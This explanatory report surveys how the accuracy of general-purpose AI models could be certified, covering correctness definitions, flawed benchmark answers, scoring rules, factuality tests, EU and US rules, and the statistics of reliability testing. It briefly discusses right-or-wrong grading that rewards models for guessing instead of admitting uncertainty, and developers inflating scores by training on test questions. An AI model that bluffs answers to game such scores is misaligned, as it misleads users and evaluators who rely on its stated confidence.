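- **Identifiable product.** A developer could meet this condition by fixing a version of the model, provided that the certificate also identified the instructions, settings and search tools that affect its answers.

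## What would count as a correct answer from a general-purpose model?

An assessor testing a ballot scanner knows the right totals before the test begins. With a general-purpose model, the assessor must first decide what to compare the answers with, because people use "correct" for several properties. An answer can match the facts, or it can match a document the user supplied. A model can be consistent, giving the same answer whenever someone repeats the question. It can also be well calibrated, meaning its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are true.

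### One set of answers, four scores

Suppose a hospital pharmacist gives a model an information sheet about a drug and asks it ten questions. The sheet is two years old, and three of its figures are out of date. The model gives every answer a confidence of 90%. The next day the pharmacist asks all ten questions again.

| Answers | True? | Matches the sheet? | Same the next day? | Stated confidence |
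|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 90% |
| 6 | Yes | Yes | No | 90% |
| 7 | Yes | No | Yes | 90% |
| 8 and 9 | No | Yes | Yes | 90% |
| 10 | No | No | Yes | 90% |
| **Score** | **7 out of 10** | **8 out of 10** | **9 out of 10** | **20 points too high** |

In answer 7 the model replaced an outdated figure with the current one, but in answers 8 and 9 it repeated outdated figures from the sheet. In answer 10 it described a drug interaction that does not exist, and it did so again the next day. A company selling this model could honestly advertise a score of 70%, 80% or 90%, depending on what it measured.

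If the pharmacist wanted a summary of the sheet, answer 7 is wrong and answers 8 and 9 are right, but the reverse is true if a patient is about to take the drug. Consistency does not help with answer 10. Calibration can improve without any answer getting better. If the model had given 70% confidence to every answer, its confidence would have matched its accuracy exactly, but the same three answers would still have been false.

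Some researchers avoid the question of truth. *Innovation* (2026), a theoretical paper on hallucination (models producing plausible falsehoods), uses a framework that defines a fact as any statement in the source documents. Under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that is not in Wikipedia, even a true one. The definition is convenient for proving theorems, but a certificate based on it would only show the pharmacist how closely a model follows its source documents.

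Consistency has received more attention recently. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 easy tasks in families of four close variants. One task was to count the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam. The best five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeats and variants. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest on this stricter measure, at 92.4%, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026).

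These figures probably exaggerate the problem for ordinary text requests, because each family started from a task that at least one model had already failed, and 73% of the wrong answers involved reading images. But the figures show that a buyer who sees a score of 97% can't assume that a model will succeed again at a task it has done once.

### Grading and its errors

The simplest way to grade an answer is to compare it with a reference answer, but even well-known tests contain wrong reference answers. Humanity's Last Exam is a test of 2,500 expert-level questions that AI companies often cite. According to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam*, its makers invited the public to report mistakes and removed the confirmed ones in early 2025. For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) then rechecked the whole exam with outside experts and several AI models. They accepted 668 questions unchanged,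 revised 1,143 and could not settle the remaining 689.

Some of the 1,143 revisions changed only the worked solution, which graders ignore, so the total overstates the number of wrong answers. But many revisions did affect scores. After the repairs, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rose from 33% to 43% overall, and from 14% to 52% on the questions where the reviewers had changed the wording or the answer.

One of the corrections shows how hard it can be to say which answer is right. The question described a technique in which one model drafts words and another accepts or rejects them, and asked how many words would be accepted if the two models were identical. The original answer was slightly fewer than all of them, because computer chips round numbers differently in different operations. Zhai and colleagues changed it to all of them, as the theory predicts. Yet an engineer who measured a real system might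 find the original answer more accurate.

The repairs raised every model's score but left the seven models in the main results in the same order. Faulty reference answers may therefore have little effect on rankings while making an absolute figure, such as a certified error rate, badly wrong. They also distort measurements of calibration. Scale Labs reported calibration errors above 80% when the exam first appeared, and took them as strong evidence of hallucination. GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 45 to 36 after the repairs, so some of that apparent overconfidence may have come from models that were rightly sure of answers the exam marked wrong. The repaired exam may have its own bias, because the reviewers used AI models to help find mistakes, although human experts made the final decisions.

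*Intelligence Benchmarking*, a guide by the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, describes HLE-Diamond as a newer, refined selection of 1,000 questions from the exam, half testing reasoning and half testing knowledge. A cleaner set of questions should give more accurate scores, but an assessor would still need an estimate of how many reference answers are wrong.

Long answers rarely have a single reference answer, so graders split them into separate claims and check each one against sources. In *Long-form factuality in large language models*, Wei and colleagues (2024) had a model do this with Google searches. It agreed with paid human raters on 72% of about 16,000 claims. The researchers examined 100 of the disagreements and sided with the model in 76. This implies the model misjudged about 7% of all the claims, even if it was right whenever the raters agreed with it. The human raters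 did worse, so human grading is not an error-free standard either.

A grader also has to open the sources a model cites. *Building a Vocabulary for AI Assurance* points out that models may cite books that do not exist, or real sources that do not contain the claim. Even a careful grader will approve a false answer if the source is wrong, as the pharmacist's sheet was.

Many tests now use a second model as the grader, because a simple program cannot tell that "5 mg" and "five milligrams" are the same answer. An early study of this method, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng et al., 2023), found that GPT-4 agreed with people about which of two replies was better in 85% of clear cases, while people agreed with each other in 81%. However, people may prefer a reply for reasons other than its truth. Scale AI also warns that different grading models can disagree about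 borderline answers. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis reported that scores had risen slightly because it had made its grading more robust, not because the models had improved.

A grading model may also share mistakes with the model it grades, especially if both learned from similar texts. Proficiency testing of clinical laboratories has a similar problem, because an error common to most laboratories can become the reference answer. Even a good grader can be too inaccurate to confirm a very low error rate. If a model gets one answer in 1,000 wrong and the grader misjudges one in 100, most of the reported errors will be the grader's mistakes.

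### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Even with a perfect grader and perfect reference answers, a poor scoring rule could encourage false answers. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Kalai and colleagues trace hallucinations partly to the first stage of training, when a model learns from text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't learned. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage. Developers then train the model further, partly to stop it from making things up. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations survive this further training because of the tests that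 developers try to do well on.

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right then earns 0.1 points on average, while declining earns nothing, so a model gets the highest expected score by always answering. Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the other gave only partial credit.

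They propose deducting points for wrong answers. The test's instructions would tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, the average score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With t = 0.9, the penalty is 0.9/0.1 = 9 points. A model that is 95% sure should answer, because it gains 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points on average. A model that is 80% sure would lose 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, a full point, so it should decline. With t = 0.5 the penalty is 1, and with t = 0.75 it is 3 (the paper prints 2, which does not fit its own formula).

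The size of the penalty for wrong answers can reverse a ranking. In the earlier example, one system answered all 100 questions and got 90 right, while the other got 60 right and declined the rest. Right-or-wrong grading gives them 90 and 60 points. With a penalty of 9 points per wrong answer, the first system loses 90 points for its ten mistakes and ends with 0, while the second keeps its 60.

Kalai and colleagues want established tests to include such penalties, because a developer can do badly on a separate hallucination test and still top the leaderboards that people look at. They also insist that the tests state the threshold. Otherwise it is unclear how cautious a model should be, since no single policy is best for every penalty. An assessor could run the same questions at several thresholds and check whether the model makes fewer mistakes as the threshold rises.

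The rule only creates an incentive, so a model that misjudges its own confidence will still answer when it should not. It also treats all mistakes as equally bad, although a wrong dose may cause harm that a wrong birthday would not. Kalai and colleagues consider it impractical to base penalties on real harm, because harm depends on the application and the users. That objection is fair for a general test but weaker for a certificate with a narrow scope. A hospital that considers a wrong dose nine times as bad as a right one is good could set t at 0.9.

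### Factuality tests in late 2026

Today's best-known factuality tests treat "I don't know" quite differently. SimpleQA Verified, Google's revision of an OpenAI test, has 1,000 short questions on subjects such as politics, sport and art. A grading model marks each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Google's score is the harmonic mean of the percentage of all questions answered correctly and the percentage of attempted questions answered correctly. This gives a little credit for caution, but the cautious system would still score lower than the bold one, at 75 compared with 90.

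The research group Epoch AI runs the same test but reports only the share of questions answered correctly. Since August 2026, it has told models that the test is "a guessing game" with no penalty for mistakes, according to Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*. Without that instruction, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%, so their scores partly reflected their willingness to guess. With it, models decline less than 1% on average. The instruction allows a fairer comparison of how much models know, but the scores no longer show whether a model would tell a customer that it doesn't know the answer.

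The FACTS suite, also from Google, combines four tests, which cover answers from memory, answers found by searching the web, questions about images, and answers that must stick to a supplied document. Google DeepMind (2025) published 3,513 examples. Kaggle, a Google subsidiary, holds a private set and runs the tests. In March 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 85.56% on search and 78.93% on memory, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026). The overall FACTS score is the average accuracy across the four tests, so it mixes agreement with the world and agreement with a source. A buyer who cares about only one of these would learn more from the separate results.

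AA-Omniscience comes closest to the scoring that Kalai and colleagues recommend. It asks 3,000 questions in fields including law, health and software engineering. A right answer adds to the net score, a wrong answer deducts the same amount, and declining to answer leaves it unchanged, which corresponds to t = 0.5. On the version introduced in October 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. These results predate GPT-6.2 Astra. When the test first appeared, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that the best models scored only slightly above 0. Models have improved by more than the difference in scores, because the October version dropped questions that had become too easy.

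The test also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model failed to answer correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was 11%, so it gave a wrong answer to 11% of those questions, not 11% of all questions, and declined or answered partially in the rest. Combining the published figures gives a rough breakdown per 100 questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partial | Net score | Score with a penalty of 9 |
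|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 37 | 54 | about 18 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 46 | about −130 |

Claude Fable 5.1 gave more correct answers than any other model on the list, but it also gave more than four times as many wrong ones as Gemini 4 Carbon. The last column is hypothetical, because the models were not told to expect such a penalty and might have declined to answer more often if they had been. Artificial Analysis gives accuracy twice the weight of avoiding hallucination in its overall index of model intelligence, which suits some buyers better than others.

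None of these scores measures how reliable a model would be for a particular customer. Factuality tests use hard questions to tell models apart, and a tax helpline or a pharmacy receives a different mix of questions.

### Questions with no neutral reference answer

Factuality tests use questions with short, settled answers, but people also ask models about things that experts or voters dispute. Economists disagree about how many jobs a higher minimum wage would eliminate, so a good reference answer would have to describe the disagreement. Whether a government should raise the minimum wage also depends on how much someone cares about low-paid workers, employers and customers. Accreditation can establish that a laboratory measures things well, but it gives the laboratory no authority to settle that question. If the laboratory wrote its own reference answer, it would be certifying that the model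 agrees with its political views.

Even for exam questions, it can be impossible to tell whether an answer is correct. Among the questions in Humanity's Last Exam that failed the first check, Zhai and colleagues found that unsound answers in mathematics were mostly wrong, while most answers in the humanities and social sciences could not be confirmed either way. This is partly a result of their method, since they concentrated repairs on subjects where experts could reproduce an answer.

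Assessors can still check parts of a reply to a disputed question. The facts in it should be true, and it should describe each side's view in a way that the side's supporters would recognise. They can also send a model matching requests, such as for the best case for a higher minimum wage and the best case against it, and check whether it helps equally with both.

Equal treatment is sometimes a mistake, though. A model that gave equal weight to both sides on whether vaccines cause autism would mislead its users, because the evidence overwhelmingly shows that they do not. Someone therefore has to decide which questions are settled, and people with strong political views often disagree about that. An assessor could let others challenge its decisions by publishing the questions it treats as settled and the scientific bodies it relies on.

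A certificate could also exclude disputed questions. But a user might ask what the minimum wage is and then whether it is too low, without noticing that the certificate covers only the first reply.

### Accuracy in European and American law

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications or decides who is creditworthy, to reach an "appropriate level of accuracy" and perform consistently throughout their life. The developer must declare the system's level of accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use, and must keep signed test reports in its technical documentation.

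The Act does not define accuracy or set a minimum figure. The developer of a hiring tool might measure how often the tool agrees with a company's past decisions and declare 95% accuracy, even if many of those decisions were bad. However, no single minimum could suit both a tumour detector and a program that sorts job applications. Article 15 also requires the European Commission to work with measurement authorities to encourage the development of benchmarks, which could eventually limit developers' freedom to choose a flattering metric. Until then, buyers can at least check the declared figure.

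Article 15 does not apply to a general-purpose model on its own. The Act gives their developers other duties, mainly to document the models and, for the most powerful ones, to assess and reduce serious risks. But a hiring tool built on a general-purpose model has to meet Article 15, and an assessor can at least say what a right answer would be for a tool with one job.

The American rule applies to the models themselves, but only when the federal government buys them. President Trump's executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires large language models to be "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. They must be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis, give priority to "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. That December, the director of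 the White House budget office explained how agencies should apply the order in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). The following May, the Department of Energy (2026) issued instructions for applying the guidance to its own purchasing.

Agencies must ask a vendor for its acceptable-use policy, a summary document about the model, guidance for users and a way to report outputs that break the principles. They may also ask what the developer did in training to make answers more factual, and for the model's scores in the developer's own tests of accuracy or honesty. The guidance sets no passing score and does not require an independent test, so a vendor could supply every document and still have an inaccurate model. Article 15 is more useful to an assessor because it obliges the developer to commit to an accuracy figure.

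The lack of a test matters because the penalties can be serious. An agency can terminate a contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation, and Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) reported that companies could lose federal business if the government thinks their models break the rules. An official could treat an unwelcome answer as untruthful, and companies might adjust their models to avoid that risk. The order gave diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of an ideological dogma, a political judgement that many Americans reject. Vought's guidance quotes the neutrality principle without the example.

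Vought defended the policy as a way of "increasing trust" in AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts*. The government is also acting as a customer, and customers may decide what to buy. The guidance does not regulate models sold to anyone else, and it discourages agencies from demanding trade secrets such as a model's internal parameters. Developers already write most of the required documents.

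The order's requirement that models acknowledge uncertainty is sensible, and an assessor could test it with the penalties Kalai and colleagues propose. But the guidance lets agencies rely on whatever scores the developer supplies. If those scores come from tests that mark answers only as right or wrong, an agency following a truth-seeking rule could choose the model that guesses most often.

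## How much testing would a reliability claim need?

Suppose an assessor wants to certify that a model gets fewer than 1 in 1,000 of a hospital's dosing questions wrong. Answering 3,000 questions without a mistake would be just enough to support the claim at the usual 95% confidence. But this assumes that the questions are independent and typical of what pharmacists ask, and that the grader never makes a mistake. If any of these assumptions fails, the assessor needs a longer test or has to make a weaker claim.

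### Counting error-free answers

If a model gets a fraction p of its answers wrong, its chance of getting any one answer right is 1 − p, and its chance of getting n in a row right is (1 − p)ⁿ. The assessor chooses a confidence level C, usually 95%, and asks enough questions that a model with an error rate of p would have at most a 5% chance of a perfect score:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C, so n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p).

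| Error rate to rule out | Correct answers needed at 95% | Correct answers needed at 99% | Checking time at 95%, one minute each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 459 | 5 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 | 50 hours |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 | 500 hours |
| One in a million | about 3 million | about 4.6 million | 50,000 hours |

If a model makes no errors in the test, the number of questions needed for 95% confidence is about 3 divided by the claimed maximum error rate, so a claim ten times stricter needs ten times as many questions. Raising the confidence to 99% requires only about 50% more. For a claim of one error in a million, checking the answers would take one person about 25 years of full-time work at one minute per answer, which is quick for a medical answer.

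The 95% means that a model with an error rate of 0.1% would pass the 2,995-question test only about 1 time in 20, not that a model that passes has a 95% chance of meeting the claim. If a developer submitted 20 models with that error rate, there would be a 64% chance that at least one would pass.

A test that allows no errors also rejects many models whose error rates are within the limit. A model with an error rate of 0.05%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of answering all 2,995 questions correctly. The assessor can make the test fairer by allowing a few errors, but must then ask more questions.

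| Errors allowed | Questions needed to rule out 0.1% at 95% | Chance that a model at 0.05% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 22% |
| 1 | 4,742 | 31% |
| 2 | about 6,300 | 39% |
| 5 | about 10,500 | 57% |
| 10 | about 17,000 | 76% |

The assessor has to decide how many errors to allow before the test starts. Suppose it plans for a perfect score on 2,995 questions, sees one mistake, and extends the test to 4,742 questions, the length for a test planned to allow one error. A model with an error rate of 0.1% then has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%, and each further extension would raise that chance.

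### Questions that overlap or leave something out

Ten questions about the same drug are not ten independent trials, because a model that has the drug's maximum dose wrong will probably fail several of them. Mouzouni (2026), in *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, gives a correction for repeated answers to one question, and survey researchers use the same correction for people from the same household. If the questions come in groups of m, and errors within a group have a correlation of ρ, then n questions are worth about

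n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For 3,000 questions in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.2, this gives 3,000/2.8, or about 1,070. A perfect score then rules out an error rate of 0.28%, not 0.1%, and the assessor would need about 8,400 questions to support the original claim. The correction is only a rough guide for rare errors.

The assessor also has to get ρ from another source, because a test without errors contains no information about whether errors cluster. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found that a run without failures should sometimes give an assessor less confidence than a run with a few. One likely reason is that the trials in a run without failures may have been so alike that they amounted to only a few separate tests, while scattered failures suggest that the trials were less alike.

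A similar problem arises when an assessor asks the same questions repeatedly. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report for NIST by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the particular questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on the wider set of similar questions. An assessor who asks 100 questions 30 times each gets 3,000 answers and a precise figure for benchmark accuracy. But if the correlation between answers to the same question is 0.5, those answers estimate generalized accuracy only about as precisely as single answers to 190 independent questions would.

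NIST's *New Report*, a summary of this work, says that some pairs of models may differ significantly in their accuracy on a benchmark's own questions but not in their accuracy on the wider range of similar questions. The researchers analysed results from 22 models on three well-known tests. They recommend a statistical model that separates the difficulty of each question from the ability of each AI model. This narrows the margins of error but requires more assumptions. Assessors can also use it to find suspicious questions and see where the variation in scores comes from. The AI models averaged about 83% both on puzzles about small tables and on questions about logical validity. On the table puzzles, their answers were more consistent across repeated attempts at the same question, but their accuracy varied more from question to question. An assessor would therefore learn more about accuracy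 on the table puzzles by adding new questions than by repeating old ones.

Even generalized accuracy covers only questions like those in the test, and customers may ask different ones. Suppose 5% of a hospital's requests concern doses for newborn babies, and the model gets 10% of those wrong. Its overall error rate is at least 0.5%, even if it correctly answers all 2,995 questions in a test that includes none about newborn doses. Adding more questions of the same kind would not reveal these errors.

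### What the grader adds

Grading errors, which can outnumber a good model's own mistakes, matter even more in a test that allows no errors. If a model's true error rate is 0.1% and the grader marks 1% of correct answers wrong, the measured error rate is about 1.1%. The model's chance of a perfect score on 2,995 questions is then less than one in a trillion. A longer test would not help, because the grader would keep making mistakes at the same rate.

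The assessor would do better to have a person recheck every answer the grader fails, or about 110 in 10,000, than to try to subtract the grader's mistakes. If it measured the grader on 10,000 answers that it knew to be good, it would know the 1% figure only to within about 0.2 percentage points, which is twice the error rate it wants to measure.

That still leaves the wrong answers that the grader passes. The assessor can estimate how many there are by planting answers it knows to be wrong. If the grader catches 299 out of 299, the assessor can use the formula for error-free answers to claim a miss rate below 1%. But the planted mistakes have to resemble the model's own, and the assessor may not think to plant mistakes that the grader and the model share.

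The grader should also record what kind of mistake the model made, since recommending an overdose is worse than refusing a harmless request. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) reports that conclusions can be dangerously optimistic when failure records don't separate false alarms from missed dangers, even if the assessor tries to interpret the records cautiously. The paper's calculations assume that the assessor knows the right answer in every case, so doubtful reference answers would add uncertainty.

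### The limits of testing alone

In 1993 two pairs of researchers considered what this arithmetic means for software that controls aircraft and other dangerous equipment. They focused on failure rates below about one per ten million hours, the range that includes SIL 3 and SIL 4.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for 10 billion hours on average before failing. Waiting for one failure would take about 1.14 million years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies, and a good estimate would need far more than one failure.

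Testing can still take impractically long when engineers fix each bug as it appears and project the improvement forward. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an experimental program whose failure rate had dropped from 98% of inputs to under 0.08% as programmers removed the first few bugs. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

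*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains that testing improves reliability more slowly over time because testers tend to find the faults that cause frequent failures first. The remaining faults cause failures less often and are harder to find. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

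They also worked out what an error-free test says about the future. If an observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate and sees no failure for a time t₀, the chance of no failure for a further time t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

So the system has an even chance of lasting as long again as it already has. For a model that has answered 3,000 questions correctly, the formula gives a 91% chance that the next 300 answers are all correct, but only a 50% chance that the next 3,000 are.

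Littlewood and Strigini then asked whether other evidence, such as the developer's record, could make up the difference. If all n of the developer's previous products met the target, and the observer had no opinion beforehand, the probability that the next one will is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, there is still a 1 in 12 chance that the next product will miss the target. Mathematical proofs can help, but they apply to a formal description of the software and its surroundings, which may not match reality. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining such evidence with testing raises confidence, but not nearly enough for the levels they had in mind.

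These arguments don't rule out more modest claims. Littlewood says in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that "relatively modest" levels of reliability can be justified scientifically. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

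AI models also have a testing advantage over flight software. Butler and Finelli noted that testing becomes feasible when a system receives few inputs in service but can be tested quickly. A system that handles one input a month and takes a tenth of a second to test on each one could in theory meet their target after 16 days of testing. They thought this seldom applied to real-time control systems, but developers can run many copies of a chat model at once. Mouzouni put the cost of collecting 20 answers per question from GPT-4.1, across five tests, at no more than about $168. Deciding whether the answers are right is harder, and Butler and Finelli warned that it can take longer than producing them.

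### Can earlier evidence shorten the test?

Strigini later worked on a method called conservative Bayesian inference, which lets an assessor count evidence from before the test. Ordinary Bayesian inference starts with a probability for every possible error rate, which few assessors could justify. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) presents the conservative version, in which the assessor only has to state a confidence θ that the error rate is no higher than some goal ε, which is stricter than the claim p. Of the sets of probabilities that fit this statement, the calculation then uses the one least favourable to the product.

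If the test produces no errors, the least favourable case is that the product either just meets the goal or just misses the claim. The assessor's confidence in the claim after n correct answers is then

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

Zhao and colleagues applied this to the claim that an autonomous car causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers. With no earlier evidence, supporting the claim at 95% confidence takes 275 million miles without a death. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers needs only 69 million. One who is 10% confident needs 476 million, so the method can also lengthen the test.

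For a model with a claimed error rate of 0.1% and a goal of 0.01%, the same formula gives 830 correct answers if the assessor starts with 90% confidence and 5,710 if it starts with 10%. The standard calculation gives 2,995.

Initial confidence justifies less testing only if good evidence supports it. For a car, Zhao and colleagues suggest that this evidence could come from a simple backup system that stops the vehicle safely and that engineers can verify by conventional means. A general-purpose model has no comparable part, but a narrow product might have one. The insulin device UpDoc, for example, is thought to use fixed dosing rules.

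Errors during the test also increase the amount of testing required. In one of their examples, a single death raises the requirement to 3.88 billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion for a Bayesian calculation that starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely. No amount of testing can support a claim stricter than the goal, because the assessor's initial statement gives no information about lower error rates.

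A developer might also want to count tests of its previous model. Zhao and colleagues consider a car that has driven 69 million miles without a death before the company updates its software. If the assessor is 99% confident that the new version is no worse, the new version needs about 19 million more miles. At 80% confidence it needs about 170 million, more than the original version did, because the assessor is no longer relying on direct evidence that the product meets the goal. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) is stricter and requires all the tests behind a reliability claim to use the same version.

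Salako and Muhammad (2025) point out in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* that the most conservative starting point depends on the claim. An assessor who works out a cautious starting point for "the error rate is below 0.1%" and reuses it for "the next 1,000 answers will all be right" may get an optimistic result. Salako and Zhao add that when trials may be correlated, an assessor with too little initial confidence should not test at all, because a long run of successes would eventually reduce that confidence.

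### A "reliability level" from repeated answers

Mouzouni proposes a cheaper certificate that needs no access to the inside of the model and no assumptions about how it makes mistakes. It has four steps:

1. Ask the model each test question several times, usually ten.
2. Group the answers that mean the same thing and find the most common one.
3. Have a person check that answer for a random batch of 50 to 100 questions.
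4. Divide the number of questions with a correct most common answer by n + 1, where n is the size of the batch.

The result is the model's "reliability level" for that task. On 500 questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, GPT-4.1's reliability level was 94.6%, which corresponds to 474 correct answers divided by 501.

The extra 1 comes from a method called conformal calibration, which ranks the questions by how far down the model's list of answers the right one appears. If a new question comes from the same source as the batch, it is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking. This gives a minimum probability that the most common answer to the new question is right, regardless of how the model makes its mistakes.

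Mouzouni calls the reliability level a lower bound on later accuracy, but this is true only on average over all the batches the assessor might have drawn. A lucky batch gives a level that is too high. If a model gets 50 out of 50 questions right, its reliability level is 50/51, or 98.0%, but the zero-error formula gives a lower bound of only 94.2% at 95% confidence. For 474 out of 500, the 95% confidence bound is about 92.9%. GPT-4.1 got 95.6% on a separate set of 500 questions, so its level was not too high. A certificate should still give the 95% confidence bound, because a buyer has only one batch to go by.

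The level also describes the most common of ten answers, but a customer usually gets just one. On GSM8K, GPT-4.1's error rate was 6.4% for single answers and 4.6% for the most common of ten. The level doesn't apply to each question separately either, so a model at 94.6% could be right on every addition problem and wrong on most problems about percentages.

When the most common answer is not reliable enough, the method produces a short list of answers that should include a right one at a chosen rate. With a 90% target, GPT-4.1's lists fell short on three of the five tests, at 84%, 79% and 71%. Mouzouni attributes the shortfall to questions that the model got wrong in all 20 attempts, since no list drawn from those answers could include a right one.

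The guarantee also requires the batch and the questions in service to be exchangeable, as they would be if the batch had been drawn at random from all of them together. A random sample of a hospital's recent requests might come close to this, at least until the model or its use changes. Questions from a public test don't meet the requirement, because developers may have trained their models on them and because customers ask about other things. Mouzouni therefore advises companies to use questions from their own field. The 94.6% figure applies to grade-school mathematics problems like those in GSM8K, not to questions about tax or medicine.

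### Claims an assessor could afford

For a single, well-defined use, an assessor can feasibly rule out an error rate of 1%, and probably one of 0.1%. If the assessor allows two errors and asks questions in groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.2 between errors in the same group, it needs about 1,800 answers for the 1% claim and about 17,600 for the 0.1% claim. Checking them at a minute each would take about 30 and 290 hours, respectively. That is a reasonable amount of work for a product that many hospitals would use, and a good automatic grader could reduce it.

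Ruling out an error rate of 0.01% would take about 176,000 answers on the same assumptions, which is too many for people to check in most fields. A claim of one error in a million is realistic only where a program can identify correct answers with near certainty, as NIST's server does for encryption software. Some arithmetic and programming tasks nearly meet this condition, but medical and legal advice does not.

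A general-purpose model has many uses, and a single test across all of them can hide a high error rate in one of them. If dosing questions make up 1% of requests and the model gets 9% of them wrong, they add only 0.09 percentage points to its overall error rate. An assessor could then correctly certify an overall error rate below 0.1% despite the dosing errors. To prevent this, the assessor would have to test each important use separately, and testing 100 uses would take about 1.8 million answers.

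## Why might a certified error rate stop being true?

A certified error rate describes only the version of the product that was tested and the requests used in the test, however many answers the assessor checks. Customers may later ask harder questions, and the supplier may change the product without changing its name. The rate may also have been too low from the start, if the developer had seen the test questions or submitted only the best of several results.

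### Harder questions, same model

Suppose a hospital's model errs on 0.2% of easy requests, such as looking up a standard adult dose, and 8.2% of hard ones, such as adjusting the dose for failing kidneys. Its overall error rate is the average of these two rates, weighted by each type's share of requests, as in the tax helpline example.

| Share of hard requests | Errors on easy requests | Errors on hard requests | Overall error rate |
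|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.18 points | 0.82 points | 1.0% |
| 22.5% | 0.16 points | 1.85 points | 2.0% |
| 50% | 0.10 points | 4.10 points | 4.2% |

The model is the same in all three rows. A certificate for "under 2%" would become false once hard requests reached 22.5% of the total, and the certificate could contribute to that if pharmacists who trusted it began bringing the model their difficult cases. Certifying the two rates separately would be safer, because each hospital could then calculate its overall error rate from its own mix of requests.

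The right answers can also change. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) distinguishes data drift, in which the requests change, from concept drift, in which the relationship between a request and the desired answer changes. If a regulator halves the maximum dose of a drug, a model that keeps giving the old figure becomes wrong. The assessor's reference answer becomes wrong too, so repeating the old test would not reveal the error.

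### One name, many products

Customers usually reach a model through a service, and a supplier can change the service without changing the model. The supplier can rewrite the system instructions, which the model receives before each user's message, update the documents the model searches, or connect a new tool, such as a calculator. Some suppliers route requests between models to save money. If a router sends 30% of requests to a cheaper model with a 3% error rate and the rest to one with a 0.5% error rate, the overall rate is 1.25%, although neither model has changed.

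The same model can perform differently from one supplier to the next. *Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) compared 19 services running gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. Accuracy ranged from 41.5% to 51.0% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and from 80.5% to 86.2% on HumanEval+, a programming test.

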